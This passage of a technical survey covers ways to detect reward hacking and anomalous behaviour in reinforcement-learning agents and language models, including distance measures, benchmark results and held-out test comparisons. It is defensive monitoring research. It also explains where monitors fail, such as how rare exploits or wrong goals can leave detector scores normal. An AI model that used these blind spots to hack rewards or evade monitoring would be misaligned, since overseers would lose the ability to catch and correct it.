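the average log-likelihood ratio when $P$ is producing the actions. If $P$ is (0.86, 0.09, 0.05) and $Q$ is the reference policy from the example, it is 0.041 nats per step. To reach odds of 100 to 1 takes 4.6 nats, or about 111 steps on average, so the KL divergence also governs detection delay, the time between a change in behaviour and the alarm.

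An agent can have low average surprisal under the reference and still behave very differently from it, because average surprisal equals the agent's own entropy plus its KL divergence from the reference. For the agent that always takes A, the KL divergence is 0.105 nats, more than twice that of the agent that takes C too often. Its entropy is zero, so its average surprisal is also 0.105 nats, compared with 0.358 for the reference itself.

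KL divergence is not symmetric, and it becomes infinite if $P$ ever takes an action to which $Q$ gives zero probability. Two other measures avoid both problems. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their average, $M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M).$$

The Hellinger distance compares square roots of probabilities. In the form that Pan and colleagues use, which many textbooks call the squared distance, it is

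$$\mathrm{Hellinger}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_a\left(\sqrt{P(a)}-\sqrt{Q(a)}\right)^2.$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence never exceeds about 0.69 nats, and this form of the Hellinger distance never exceeds 1. By both measures, the agent that always takes A is also further from the reference than the one with extra Cs. None of these distances depends on the units of a continuous action.

### Polynomaly

In 2022 Pan and colleagues tested distances of this kind on reward-hacking policies in their Polynomaly benchmark. Each of its five tasks has 10 to 23 trained policies, and the detector has to separate the problematic ones from the acceptable ones. Four tasks involve traffic, either at an on-ramp or at a bottleneck where the road narrows from four lanes to one. In the fifth, the policy tightens, relaxes or maintains a city's restrictions each day during a simulated COVID epidemic.

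The detector measures the distance between the trusted and unknown policies at regular intervals, over five of the unknown policy's episodes in traffic or 32 in the epidemic. It then reduces all these distances to one score per policy, using either their mean or their range (the largest minus the smallest). The AUROC figures were:

| Task and flaw in the proxy reward | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
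|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-ramp, goals weighted wrongly | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| On-ramp, speed measured only near the merge | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| On-ramp, speed in place of commute time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, goals weighted wrongly | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, political cost left out | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

The mean Jensen–Shannon divergence was barely better than chance for the car that stops on the ramp, at 52.7%, and slightly worse than chance for the epidemic, at 45.2%. Using the range of the Hellinger distance instead raised these figures to 71.4% and 88.1% but lowered the other three.

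The mean and the range respond to different patterns. If a policy differs from the trusted one by 0.01 on 199 steps and by 0.9 on a single step, its mean distance is 0.014 and its range is 0.89. If it differs by 0.3 on every step, its mean is 0.3 and its range is zero. In the epidemic, the problematic policies tightened restrictions before there were clear signs of infection. They may have agreed with the trusted policy on most days and disagreed sharply on a few, which would explain why the range worked better there. An engineer who doesn't know which pattern to expect should compute both, and allow for the extra false alarms from running two tests.

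Some of the differences mean little because there are so few policies. The first task has seven problematic and three acceptable policies, which makes 21 pairs, so the gap between 81.0% and 76.2% is a single pair. The improvement on the epidemic task is more substantial, from 19 to 37 correctly ordered pairs out of 42.

Pan and colleagues also report each detector's best F-1 score across all thresholds. F-1 is the harmonic mean of the true-positive rate and the share of alarms that are correct. All three detectors score 0.824 on the first task, but a detector that flagged all ten policies would get the same score, because seven of them are problematic.

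### Scoring by an inferred reward

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer what the demonstrators were aiming for, rather than describing what they did as a reference policy does. It looks for a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour would have been a good choice. Oh and Iyengar (2019), in *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this reward function to detect anomalies. Their model assumes that the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so a low inferred reward corresponds to a low likelihood. They standardise each step's reward by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, and flag scores below −2.

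The researchers trained ten versions of the reward function, which share most of one network but learn from different samples of the data. A more cautious detector raises an alarm only if the ten roughly agree. They tested the detectors on GPS records of ten people's journeys, mixing in other people's journeys and labelling some odd detours by hand so that 10% of the test journeys were anomalous. The basic detector caught 85% of the anomalous journeys, and 31% of its alarms were correct. The cautious version caught 84%, with 35% of its alarms correct. The best of four conventional detectors caught 72%, with 20% of its alarms correct. When only 5% of journeys were anomalous, the share of correct alarms fell to 16% for the basic detector and 18% for the cautious one.

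An inferred reward might be more useful than a model of the demonstrators' actions for evaluating situations that no demonstrator reached, such as a car that has spent a minute on the ramp. But many different rewards can explain the same behaviour, so the inferred one may not be the true one. If the demonstrations came from an agent that was already reward hacking, the inferred reward would tend to be that agent's proxy reward.

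### Why a small distance does not establish safety

Two sets of results show that an agent can be much less safe than a trusted policy even when its actions stay close to that policy's. Language-model developers rely on a similar link between closeness and safety when they penalise the KL divergence from an earlier version of the model, a common practice in training.

The first concerns small changes that accumulate. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studies policies that choose insulin doses for a simulated patient with diabetes, under a proxy reward that puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. One policy gives slightly less insulin than the reference at each step, so the two action distributions look much alike, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. The policy's occupancy, meaning how often it visits each state, is completely different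 from the reference's.

In a simpler example, a reference policy turns a dial up or down by one notch with equal probability, and another policy turns it up 55% of the time. The KL divergence is 0.005 nats per step. After 1,000 steps, the second policy has turned the dial up by 100 notches on average, while the reference policy's dial is typically within about 32 notches of where it started, so checking the dial's position would help tell them apart. Surprisal would not, because both actions have a probability of 0.5 under the reference. The KL divergence between whole trajectories is the sum of the divergences at each step, which is 5 nats here. A detector that averages over steps would report a tiny difference, whereas one that adds up the log-likelihood ratio for the right alternative would reach odds of about 150 to 1.

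Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty on action distributions can rule this problem out in general. They consider a proxy reward whose correlation with the true reward is $r$ in the situations that the reference policy visits. Their result holds for any $r$ between 0 and 1, any distance measure from a broad family that includes KL, and any increasing function that converts the distance into a penalty. For every such combination, there is an environment with a pair of rewards in which some policy gains more proxy reward than it loses to the penalty, yet earns less true reward than the reference policy.

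For occupancy they prove a positive result. Let $J(\pi,R)$ be the average true reward of policy $\pi$, $J(\pi,\tilde R)$ its average proxy reward, and $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ the standard deviations of the two rewards under the reference policy $\pi_0$. Then

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_0,R)}{\sigma_R}\ge\frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_0,\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\pi_0})}\right).$$

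The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ is the average of $\mu_\pi/\mu_{\pi_0}-1$ over the state–action pairs that $\pi$ visits, where $\mu$ is a policy's occupancy of each pair. If $r$ is 0.8 and $\chi^2$ is 1, the square root in the bound is 0.6. If the proxy reward rose by 0.8 standard deviations, the true reward must then have risen by at least 0.25. If the proxy rose by only 0.5, the bound is −0.125, so the true reward may have fallen.

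The result requires that the new policy never does anything that the reference policy never does. Engineers also need to estimate $r$ by measuring the true reward on at least a sample of the reference policy's behaviour. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same framework, which counts a policy as reward hacking only if its true reward is lower than the reference policy's. If the reference policy is weak, a new policy can therefore have a low true reward without counting as reward hacking.

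In training experiments, the advantage of penalising occupancy rather than action distributions depended on the task. With the best penalty strength for each method, a chi-squared penalty on occupancy gave a true reward of −47.6 in the insulin task (in thousands, where higher is better). The same type of penalty on action distributions gave −74.8, slightly worse than the reference policy's −72.6. In the traffic task, penalising action distributions worked nearly as well as penalising occupancy, with scores of −1.29 and −1.15 respectively, compared with −2.28 for the reference policy.

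The KL divergences for actions and occupancy are equal for a chatbot that receives one prompt and writes one reply. Laidlaw and colleagues show that this holds when the environment is deterministic and only one sequence of actions leads to each state. Text generated one token at a time meets these conditions, but other environments rarely do. They expect the two divergences to differ once language models hold longer conversations or use tools, as many now do.

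The second set of results concerns rare but extreme events. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines proxy rewards that are heavy-tailed under the reference policy, meaning that the probability of a reward above $x$ falls more slowly than any decaying exponential as $x$ grows. The paper assumes a deterministic environment in which the reward depends only on the final state, as when a model rates a finished reply. It proves that, for any target $M$ and any $\epsilon>0$, some policy has an average proxy reward above $M$ and a KL divergence from the reference below $\epsilon$. If the true reward is light-tailed and the heavy tail comes entirely from errors in the proxy, the proxy reward can grow without limit as the KL divergence shrinks towards zero, while the true reward approaches a value no higher than the reference policy's.

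The proof works by making very rare events less rare. Suppose the proxy reward exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^2$ under the reference policy, so it exceeds 1,000 once in a million episodes. An agent that raises this to once in 100 episodes adds more than 10 to its average reward, at a KL divergence of about 0.08 nats per episode. If it instead gets rewards above a million once in 100,000 episodes, it still adds more than 10, but the KL divergence falls to about 0.00015. The chi-squared divergence is about 100 in both cases, because it weights rare events much more heavily than KL does. Kwa and colleagues point out that measuring KL on occupancy instead of actions does not remove the weakness.

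The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them, and Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to increase the reward and the KL divergence together. They also tested two reward models for language and found them consistent with light tails. For one of them, they searched for text with extremely high reward. A policy that used the best text from this search for 1% of its replies would raise the average reward by only 0.026, at a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. They also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, training with a weak enough KL penalty can raise the true reward without limit, but they doubt that the errors are independent in practice.

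Averaging scores over episodes can hide rare misbehavior. An agent that misbehaves once in 100 episodes can have a very small average distance from the reference policy, so the detector should keep every episode's score and examine the highest and lowest as well as the mean.

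## Scoring how unfamiliar states, actions and transitions are

A novelty score requires only recordings of normal runs, not a reference policy. It can rise because of a state the agent never reached in those runs, an action it never took in a given state, or a response the environment never gave, but no single method detects all three.

### Distance and density

The Mahalanobis distance works well when normal states form a single, roughly elliptical cloud around their mean. Suppose instead that the cars in the reference runs spend half their time stopped and half travelling at 20 metres per second. Their mean speed is 10 metres per second, so a car travelling at that speed gets the lowest possible score, even though no car in the reference runs ever travelled at 10 metres per second.

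Kernel density estimation avoids this mistake by placing a small bump of probability on every recorded state and adding the bumps together:

$$z(x)=-\log\Big(\epsilon+\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}B_h(x-x_j)\Big).$$

Here $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the recorded states, $B_h$ is a bump of width $h$ with a total probability of 1, and the tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents infinite scores. With Gaussian bumps 1 metre per second wide and a negligible $\epsilon$, a car scores 1.6 when it is stopped or travelling at 20 metres per second, and about 51 when it is travelling at 10 metres per second. The method gets worse as the number of measurements in each state grows, because even normal states are then far apart and a new one often falls between the bumps.

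Both scores rise when a fault pushes the agent into states outside the normal range, but they don't change when every state is normal and only the order or timing is wrong. For example, if a sensor reports where the car was half a second ago, each reading is still a position seen in normal driving.

### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the input from them. The score is the squared difference between the original and the rebuilt version,

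$$z=\lVert x-g(f(x))\rVert^2,$$

where $f$ compresses and $g$ rebuilds. Engineers train the network only on normal data and hope that it will rebuild anything else badly.

Suppose a car measures its speed with both a wheel sensor and GPS, and in normal data the two agree. An autoencoder could compress the pair into its average and rebuild both readings from that. Readings of 20 and 22 come back as 21 and 21, an error of 2, so the score reflects the disagreement. But if both sensors read 500 metres per second, the network rebuilds them perfectly and the score is zero.

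Real autoencoders can fail in the same way. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) shows how linear autoencoders can perfectly reconstruct points far from any normal data, and connects this to nonlinear autoencoders with experiments on tabular data and images. Reconstruction error therefore rises when the usual relationships between measurements break, but may not rise when the measurements move far from normal values while keeping those relationships.

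### Ensemble disagreement and prediction error

Other detectors learn to predict the next state from the current state and action. One approach trains $M$ such models on different random samples of the normal data and measures how much their predictions $\hat s^{(m)}_{t+1}$ vary around their average $\bar s_{t+1}$:

$$z_t=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left\lVert \hat s^{(m)}_{t+1}-\bar s_{t+1}\right\rVert^2.$$

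The models' predictions tend to be similar where training data was plentiful and to differ elsewhere, so the score rises when the agent reaches an unfamiliar state or takes an unfamiliar action. The score doesn't depend on the state that actually follows. If gravity doubles while a robot is standing in a familiar position, the models all make the same wrong prediction, and the score stays low until the robot reaches an unusual state.

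Prediction error does use the observed next state. The probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM), a standard detector in this field, trains several networks that each give a probability distribution over the next state. It draws $K$ samples from each and scores the distance to the closest one:

$$z_t=\min_{m,k}\left\lVert s_{t+1}-\hat s^{(m,k)}_{t+1}\right\rVert^2.$$

This would catch the change in gravity immediately. Taking the minimum stops ordinary randomness from raising the score, but also hides some changes. If the car ahead brakes half the time in the reference data, and the samples cover both outcomes, the score stays low whether or not the car brakes, so it would also stay low if the car started braking every time.

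### Patterns over a window

A detector can also score the last $L$ states together. It reduces this window, $W_t=\{x_{t-L+1},\dots,x_t\}$, to a vector of statistics $\phi(W_t)$, such as the mean, spread, slope and autocorrelation (the correlation between a value and earlier ones). It scores this vector by its distance from the vectors of normal windows or by their density around it. For the car on the ramp, the average speed over the last 30 seconds is more informative than the current speed. The score doesn't reflect anything that the chosen statistics don't measure, and a long window can dilute a brief anomaly.

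Nasvytis and colleagues showed why windows matter by changing the pattern of random noise without changing its size. In their normal runs, the noise at each step was independent of the noise before it. At a random moment it became correlated with the noise one or two steps earlier, as might happen with a smudge on a lens. With one-step correlation, the noise $Y_t$ follows

$$Y_t=\varphi Y_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t,$$

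where $\varphi$ sets the strength of the correlation and $\varepsilon_t$ is fresh randomness.

When noise is independent at each step, the last value doesn't help predict the next, so a one-step model trained on it always predicts the average. Its error is then the size of the noise, which hasn't changed. PEDM had an average AUROC of 0.51 when the agent observed only noise, 0.59 when noise distorted its observations of a task, and 0.57 when noise altered the task's actual state.

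DEXTER, the detector developed by Nasvytis and colleagues, computes hundreds of statistics for each measurement over ten steps. It scores them with an isolation forest, an algorithm that splits the data at random values until each point is alone, which takes fewer splits for unusual points. DEXTER reached an AUROC of 0.89 on pure noise with one-step correlation and 0.83 with two-step correlation, and had the highest AUROC in 28 of the 30 other tests with correlated noise. PEDM was better at detecting severe faults that show up in a single step. On five such faults in Cartpole, a pole-balancing task, its AUROC was between 0.90 and 1.00, compared with 0.55 to 0.71 for DEXTER.

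DEXTER's 794 statistics may be far more than it needs. Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, kept the window and the isolation forests but used only two statistics for each measurement. One is the mean of the window. The other is the similarity of its latest value to the earlier ones,

$$k=s\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{w-1}(x_w-x_i)^2\right),$$

where $w$ is the length of the window and $s$ and $\sigma$ are tuning constants. This simpler detector matched or beat DEXTER in 17 of 24 tests with correlated noise and trained in about 2 seconds, against 20 minutes for DEXTER.

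Aljaafari and colleagues leave open why two statistics that don't measure autocorrelation can detect correlated noise. The statistics may detect it partly because correlation makes the latest value resemble the earlier ones. In a ten-step window of independent noise, the sum in the formula averages 18 times the noise variance. If successive values have a correlation of 0.95 and the variance is unchanged, the sum averages about 4 times the variance, so the similarity $k$ rises.

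### Eight detectors on a lunar lander

In July 2026, Mittag and colleagues compared eight detectors in OOD-RL-Bench, using the game LunarLander. The agent fires engines to land a spacecraft, and at each step it observes eight numbers describing the craft's position, speed, angle and leg contact. They fitted every detector to 30 normal episodes of one trained policy. For each of nine faults, they tested the detectors on 20 episodes of up to 500 steps, introducing the fault a third of the way through.

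These are the averages over the nine faults:

| Detector | AUROC | False positives at 95% detection | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.874 | 37.8% | 272 |
| Time-series features | 0.839 | 38.4% | 49 |
| Kernel density | 0.730 | 60.9% | 163 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 64.2% | 132 |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 66.8% | 130 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 74.3% | 109 |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.539 | 74.2% | 262 |
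| CUSUM | 0.495 | 80.6% | 146 |

Lyapunov divergence finds the moment in the reference runs most similar to the current one and measures how quickly the two runs then diverge. CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time, did no better than chance on average.

PEDM had the highest AUROC but also the longest average delay, at 272 steps. An episode without an alarm counts as a delay of 334 steps, the time from the fault to the end of the episode, so this average means that PEDM often gave no alarm. Mittag and colleagues set its threshold at the highest score from held-out normal data. Most scores after the fault were higher than normal scores from the same point in an episode, but still below that threshold.

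The best detector depended on the fault:

| Fault | What goes wrong | Best detector | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Every reading has a random error | Time-series features | 0.999 |
| Correlation break | Some readings arrive in a shuffled order | Time-series features | 0.999 |
| Sensor dropout | Readings randomly become zero | Time-series features | 0.998 |
| Regime switch | Readings shift and become more variable | Kernel density | 0.997 |
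| Dynamics scaling | Every change of state is too large | PEDM | 0.927 |
| Stuck actuator | The craft repeats an old action | Kernel density | 0.919 |
| Gradual drift | Changes of state grow over 200 steps | PEDM | 0.869 |
| Observation delay | Readings arrive several steps late | PEDM | 0.697 |
| Action-conditioned dynamics | Changes are too large only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 |

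Detection depends as much on a fault's severity as on its type. PEDM's AUROC was 0.608 when dynamics scaling made each change of state 15% too large, and 0.927 (the value in the table) when it made each change 120% too large.

Observation delay is hard to detect because the late readings are all real states. PEDM can detect that they don't fit the current action, but if the agent has been repeating the same action, a late reading fits almost as well as a current one.

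Some of the difficulty with action-conditioned dynamics may come from the labels. The benchmark labels every step after the fault begins as anomalous, including those when the main engine is off and the fault has no effect. If the engine fired on a quarter of these steps, a detector that flagged all of those and scored the rest like normal steps would have an AUROC of only 0.625.

The stuck-actuator case shows that a detector can detect a fault without identifying it. The detectors received the commanded actions, not the executed ones. Kernel density did well because the craft soon drifted into unusual positions, but other causes could have produced the same drift.

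### Comparing scores at the same timestep

The AUROC figures in these tables come from matched-time comparisons, which compare each faulty score with a clean score from the same timestep. The older approach compares scores from before and after the fault in the same episode. Lyapunov divergence had an average AUROC of 0.901 under the older approach, but this fell to 0.539 when Mittag and colleagues used matched-time comparisons.

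It fell so far because its scores tend to rise during an episode even when nothing is wrong. Suppose a detector's score climbs from 1 at step 100 to 3 at step 300 in every run, and a fault at step 166 has no effect on the score. Comparing these two steps within the faulty run makes the fault look easy to detect, because the score is higher after the fault than before it. A matched-time comparison uses step 300 of the faulty run and step 300 of a clean run with the same random seed, where the scores are the same.

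Mittag and colleagues confirmed this by labelling every step after step 166 in clean runs as anomalous. Lyapunov divergence separated these steps from the earlier ones with an AUROC of 0.812. Kernel density had an AUROC of 0.376, which means its scores tended to fall over time, so the older comparison would have made it look worse than it was.

When a fault alters the craft's movement, the faulty and clean runs diverge, so the comparison also includes the fault's later consequences. A detector in real use has no matching clean run. It can instead subtract the average clean score for that timestep and divide by the standard deviation, which should work if episodes follow a similar timetable. Spacecraft landings do, but episodes might not if the agent gets a different task each time.

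### Fifteen detectors in six environments

OOD-RL-Bench tested one policy in one game. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, November 2026) extended it to fifteen detectors and six environments, with ten separately trained policies in each environment. These were LunarLander, a swinging double pendulum, three simulated walking robots and a simplified version of the video game Breakout.

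Their new detector, ACTI, uses a forward model $q_f$, which predicts the next state, and a reverse model $q_r$, which works out the previous state from the next one. It computes

$$i_t=\log q_f(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)-\log q_r(s_t\mid s_{t+1},a_t).$$

Some normal transitions are hard to predict in either direction, and the subtraction was meant to cancel that shared difficulty. ACTI then measures how many standard deviations $i_t$ is from its clean average at that timestep and averages the result over the last 20 steps.

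ACTI had the highest average AUROC, 0.958, compared with 0.917 for PEDM. With thresholds set to catch 95% of anomalous steps, ACTI flagged 12.8% of clean steps and PEDM flagged 22.0%. Because these rates are per step, ACTI would still raise many false alarms over a long episode.

The reverse model turned out to be unnecessary. With the same processing, the forward model alone had almost the same AUROC (0.002 higher, 95% interval −0.001 to 0.004) and raised the alarm about two steps sooner. Mittag and colleagues recommend using the forward-only version. They suggest that correcting for the timestep may already remove most of the difficulty the reverse model was meant to cancel.

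Simpler changes contributed more. At a medium severity, averaging over 20 steps raised AUROC by 0.040 but delayed the alarm by about four steps. Correcting for the timestep raised AUROC by 0.009 and made the alarm 16 steps earlier. Giving the models the agent's actions added 0.010 across all severities. In a pilot with one policy and no matched-time comparison, the actions had seemed to add 0.09.

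Mittag and colleagues labelled the later part of each clean run as anomalous, and eight of the fifteen detectors, including PEDM and ACTI, appeared to detect anomalies even though there were none. DEXTER did not, which is reassuring because Nasvytis and colleagues had evaluated it by comparing steps within the same episode. With matched-time comparisons, DEXTER's AUROC was 0.905, a little below PEDM's, but it took about 18 milliseconds to score a transition, roughly 10,000 times as long as ACTI.

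The number of measurements also affects how well the simpler scores work. On LunarLander, with eight measurements, kernel density did better than the Mahalanobis distance (0.816 versus 0.753). On the humanoid robot, with 45, it did worse (0.666 versus 0.959).

The 0.958 isn't comparable with the 0.874 from July because the main averages leave out the hardest faults. Before running any detector, Mittag and colleagues checked whether they could control each fault's severity in each environment. Only four faults passed this check in all six environments: sensor noise, sensor dropout, regime switch and stuck actuator. Observation delay and action-conditioned dynamics each failed in four environments. In the environments where observation delay passed, ACTI's AUROC was only about 0.68.

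### Why a wrong goal can leave the score normal

These benchmarks all inject faults into the agent's sensors, actuators or environment, and none tests an agent with a misaligned goal. The detectors that did best on them are poorly suited to finding such an agent.

To see why, take a detector that scores each transition by the surprisal of the next state under its dynamics model $q$, minus the entropy $H(s,a)$ of the environment's true response $P$. If $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ is the occupancy of policy $\pi$, the average score is

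$$\sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\left[-\log q(s'\mid s,a)-H(s,a)\right]=\sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(P(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid s,a)\right).$$

If the model is accurate wherever the agent goes, every KL divergence on the right is zero. The policy only changes the weights in the average, so the average is zero whatever the agent is trying to do. Suppose a fault changes the environment's response to a state and action from $P$ to $P'$. If the model matches $P$, the average score for that state and action becomes $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P'\|P)+H(P')-H(P)$, which is positive unless the fault lowers the entropy of the response by at least $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P'\|P)$.

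For example, the car that stops on the ramp applies no acceleration and stays where it is, exactly as a dynamics model would predict. Its own movement is probably easier to predict than that of a car correctly merging into traffic, so the stopped car may look more normal.

In practice, a wrong goal can change a dynamics model's score for two other reasons. First, PEDM doesn't subtract the entropy, so its average score shifts when the agent moves to a part of the environment that is more or less random. Second, no model is accurate everywhere, and an agent with a wrong goal may go to places where the model had little training data, which raises the score. Training the model on more varied data would make this second kind of detection worse, because it depends on the model's prediction errors.

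Dependable detection of a wrong goal has to come from the agent's choice of actions, which a reference policy can score, or from its occupancy. Laidlaw and colleagues calculate occupancy by adding up, over all steps $t$, the probability that the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$. They give step $t$ a weight of $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, so later steps count for less. With the same weights, the average true reward is

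$$J(\pi,R)=\sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a).$$

If two policies earn different true rewards, their occupancies must differ. So whenever an agent does worse than the reference, there is a difference for an occupancy score to detect, provided the recorded states and actions include everything the true reward depends on.

The November study included a simple unfamiliarity score, the Mahalanobis distance of each state–action pair from normal ones. It ranked tenth of the fifteen detectors, with an AUROC of 0.862, and adding it to ACTI brought no improvement. An engineer choosing detectors from these results would probably drop it, although it is better suited than a dynamics model to detecting an agent that goes to the wrong places in an environment that is working normally.

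Occupancy has its own weakness because improvements to a policy change it too. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) examines this in four small grid-based games, comparing a safe policy, a hacking policy and an ideal policy trained on the true reward. In many cases, no penalty on distance from the safe policy's occupancy ranked the ideal policy above both of the others.

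For example, suppose the safe policy earns a proxy reward of 10, the ideal policy earns 12 at a distance of 2 from it, and the hacking policy earns 20 at a distance of 3. The ideal policy beats the safe one only if the penalty is below 1 per unit of distance, and beats the hacking one only if it is above 8, so no penalty makes the ideal policy come out ahead of both. Detection is easier because the hacking policy only needs to score higher than the ideal one, as it would here. But an alarm set to catch the hacking policy at 3 would be close to flagging the ideal policy at 2.

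*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen et al., 2024) tested novelty scores on an agent with a wrong goal. The agent was trained in CoinRun with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level, and it ignores the coin when it is somewhere else. The agent handed control to an expert whenever a score crossed a threshold, and the researchers measured how often it got the coin for a given amount of help, over 1,000 levels.

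They first tried scores based on how uncertain the agent was about its next action. These mostly triggered requests for help when the agent reached the right-hand wall, after it had already passed the coin. They then tried Deep SVDD, a method that trains a network to map normal inputs close to a single point and scores new inputs by their distance from it. It did about as well as asking for help at random when applied to the agent's internal features, and the requests had no apparent connection with the coin being in the wrong place. It did worse on the raw images, perhaps because the coin takes up so few pixels.

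The images did contain the necessary information. Trinh and colleagues trained a separate network on levels with a moved coin to decide when to request help. It requested help on 11.4% of steps with the coin in view and never without it. A similar network that received only the agent's internal features requested help less often with the coin in view (6.1%) than without it (13.4%). It had learned to request help near ledges, where the coin often was. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features don't represent the coin. During training, the agent could earn the reward by running to the right, so it never needed to detect the coin.

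This is only one agent in one game, but the explanation could apply to other agents that learned to ignore part of their task. A novelty score computed from the agent's own features may not reflect changes in the things the agent wrongly ignores. Engineers can reduce this risk by choosing the detector's inputs themselves, starting with whatever the true reward depends on. In CoinRun, they would record the distance between the agent and the coin.

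## Comparing the proxy reward with held-out measures of the task

Unlike likelihood or novelty, a held-out measure can show whether an agent is failing at its task, if engineers choose it well and keep it separate from training.

### Setting up the comparison

The held-out measure should be closer to the true reward than the proxy is, even if it is too slow or expensive to compute for every episode. For the car on the ramp, it could be commute time. For a coding agent rewarded for passing tests it can see, it could be a set of hidden tests. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes training language models this way on 1,461 programming-contest problems. A leaky evaluator supplied the reward, and the researchers used a strict one only for auditing. Both evaluators scored the same programs, so the gap is the difference between their pass rates.

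Engineers also have to avoid using the held-out measure to select a model. Suppose they test 20 checkpoints, each on a fresh sample of 125 tasks, and deploy the one that passes the most hidden tests. If every checkpoint really passes on 80% of tasks, the best score will still average about 87% by luck. The gap between the proxy reward and the held-out measure will then look about seven points smaller than it is. They can avoid this by choosing the checkpoint on a separate set of tasks.

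The next step is to apply the measure to a random sample of finished episodes. Reading the episodes with the highest anomaly scores will probably find more hacks per hour, but it can't show how common hacks are.

Finally, the engineer needs to know how large the gap normally is. If the proxy and the held-out measure have different units, the engineer can standardise both:

$$D_t=\frac{P_t-P_0}{\sigma_P}-\frac{H_t-H_0}{\sigma_H}.$$

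Here $P_t$ and $H_t$ are the current batch's average proxy reward and held-out measure, with higher values better for both. $P_0$ and $H_0$ are their averages over normal batches, and $\sigma_P$ and $\sigma_H$ are the standard deviations of the batch averages. If the proxy rises by two standard deviations while the held-out measure falls by one, $D_t$ is 3. In normal batches $D_t$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two averages. If $\rho=0.8$, this standard deviation is 0.63, so a value of 3 would be very unusual.

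### Why a falling correlation is a weak signal

Some detectors track the correlation between proxy and true reward across episodes and raise an alarm when it falls. But correlation does not depend on the average level of either reward. Suppose three episodes have proxy rewards of 10, 12 and 14 and true rewards of 5, 6 and 7. The agent then learns a hack, and the next three episodes have proxy rewards of 20, 22 and 24 and true rewards of 1, 2 and 3. The correlation is 1 in both sets, although the average true reward has fallen from 6 to 2.

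Pan and colleagues found reward hacking despite strong positive correlations between the proxy and true rewards. For a given network size, they ran 30 episodes with a checkpoint from the first 1% of training and 30 with one from the point where the proxy reward peaked. The correlation was lower at the later checkpoint but still high. It was negative only on the on-ramp task where average speed stood in for commute time. That task also showed some of the worst hacking, and the most strongly correlated pairs of rewards showed none, so correlation is somewhat informative, but a strong positive correlation doesn't rule out hacking.

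Correlation can also fall when nothing is wrong. Suppose the true reward equals the proxy plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the agent becomes more consistent and the proxy's standard deviation across episodes shrinks from 3 to 0.5, the correlation drops from 0.95 to 0.45. The estimate is also imprecise with only 30 episodes, where a measured correlation of 0.6 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.31 to 0.79.

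Pan and colleagues also found that the true reward can drop suddenly. They tested nine proxy rewards, and for five of them more capable agents earned less true reward. In four of these cases, the proxy reward rose sharply and the true reward fell sharply at a critical network size. A team that measured the gap on small networks and extrapolated would have missed the drop. But when Pan and colleagues let the simulated cars choose their acceleration more finely, the proxy reward stayed roughly constant while the true reward declined.

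These drops appeared between agents of different sizes, so they don't show that the true reward will drop abruptly within a single training run. They are a good reason to repeat the held-out comparison for every new model, even if the previous one did well.

### How many tasks it takes

Suppose that, when a coding agent's program passes the visible tests, it normally fails the hidden ones 5% of the time because of ordinary bugs. The engineer wants to know whether that rate has risen. If the normal rate is $p_0$ and the raised rate is $p_1$, the required number of programs is about

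$$n=\left(\frac{z_\alpha\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+z_\beta\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2.$$

For a one-sided test at the 1% level, $z_\alpha$ is 2.326. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise, $z_\beta$ is 0.842. With a rise from 5% to 12%, the fraction is $(2.326\times0.218+0.842\times0.325)/0.07=11.15$, and its square is 124.3, so the engineer needs 125 programs.

The formula treats the 5% as known exactly. If the engineer has to estimate it from a reference sample of the same size, both samples must be larger:

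| Rise in hidden failures | Normal rate known | Normal rate estimated (each sample) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to 12% | 125 | 317 |
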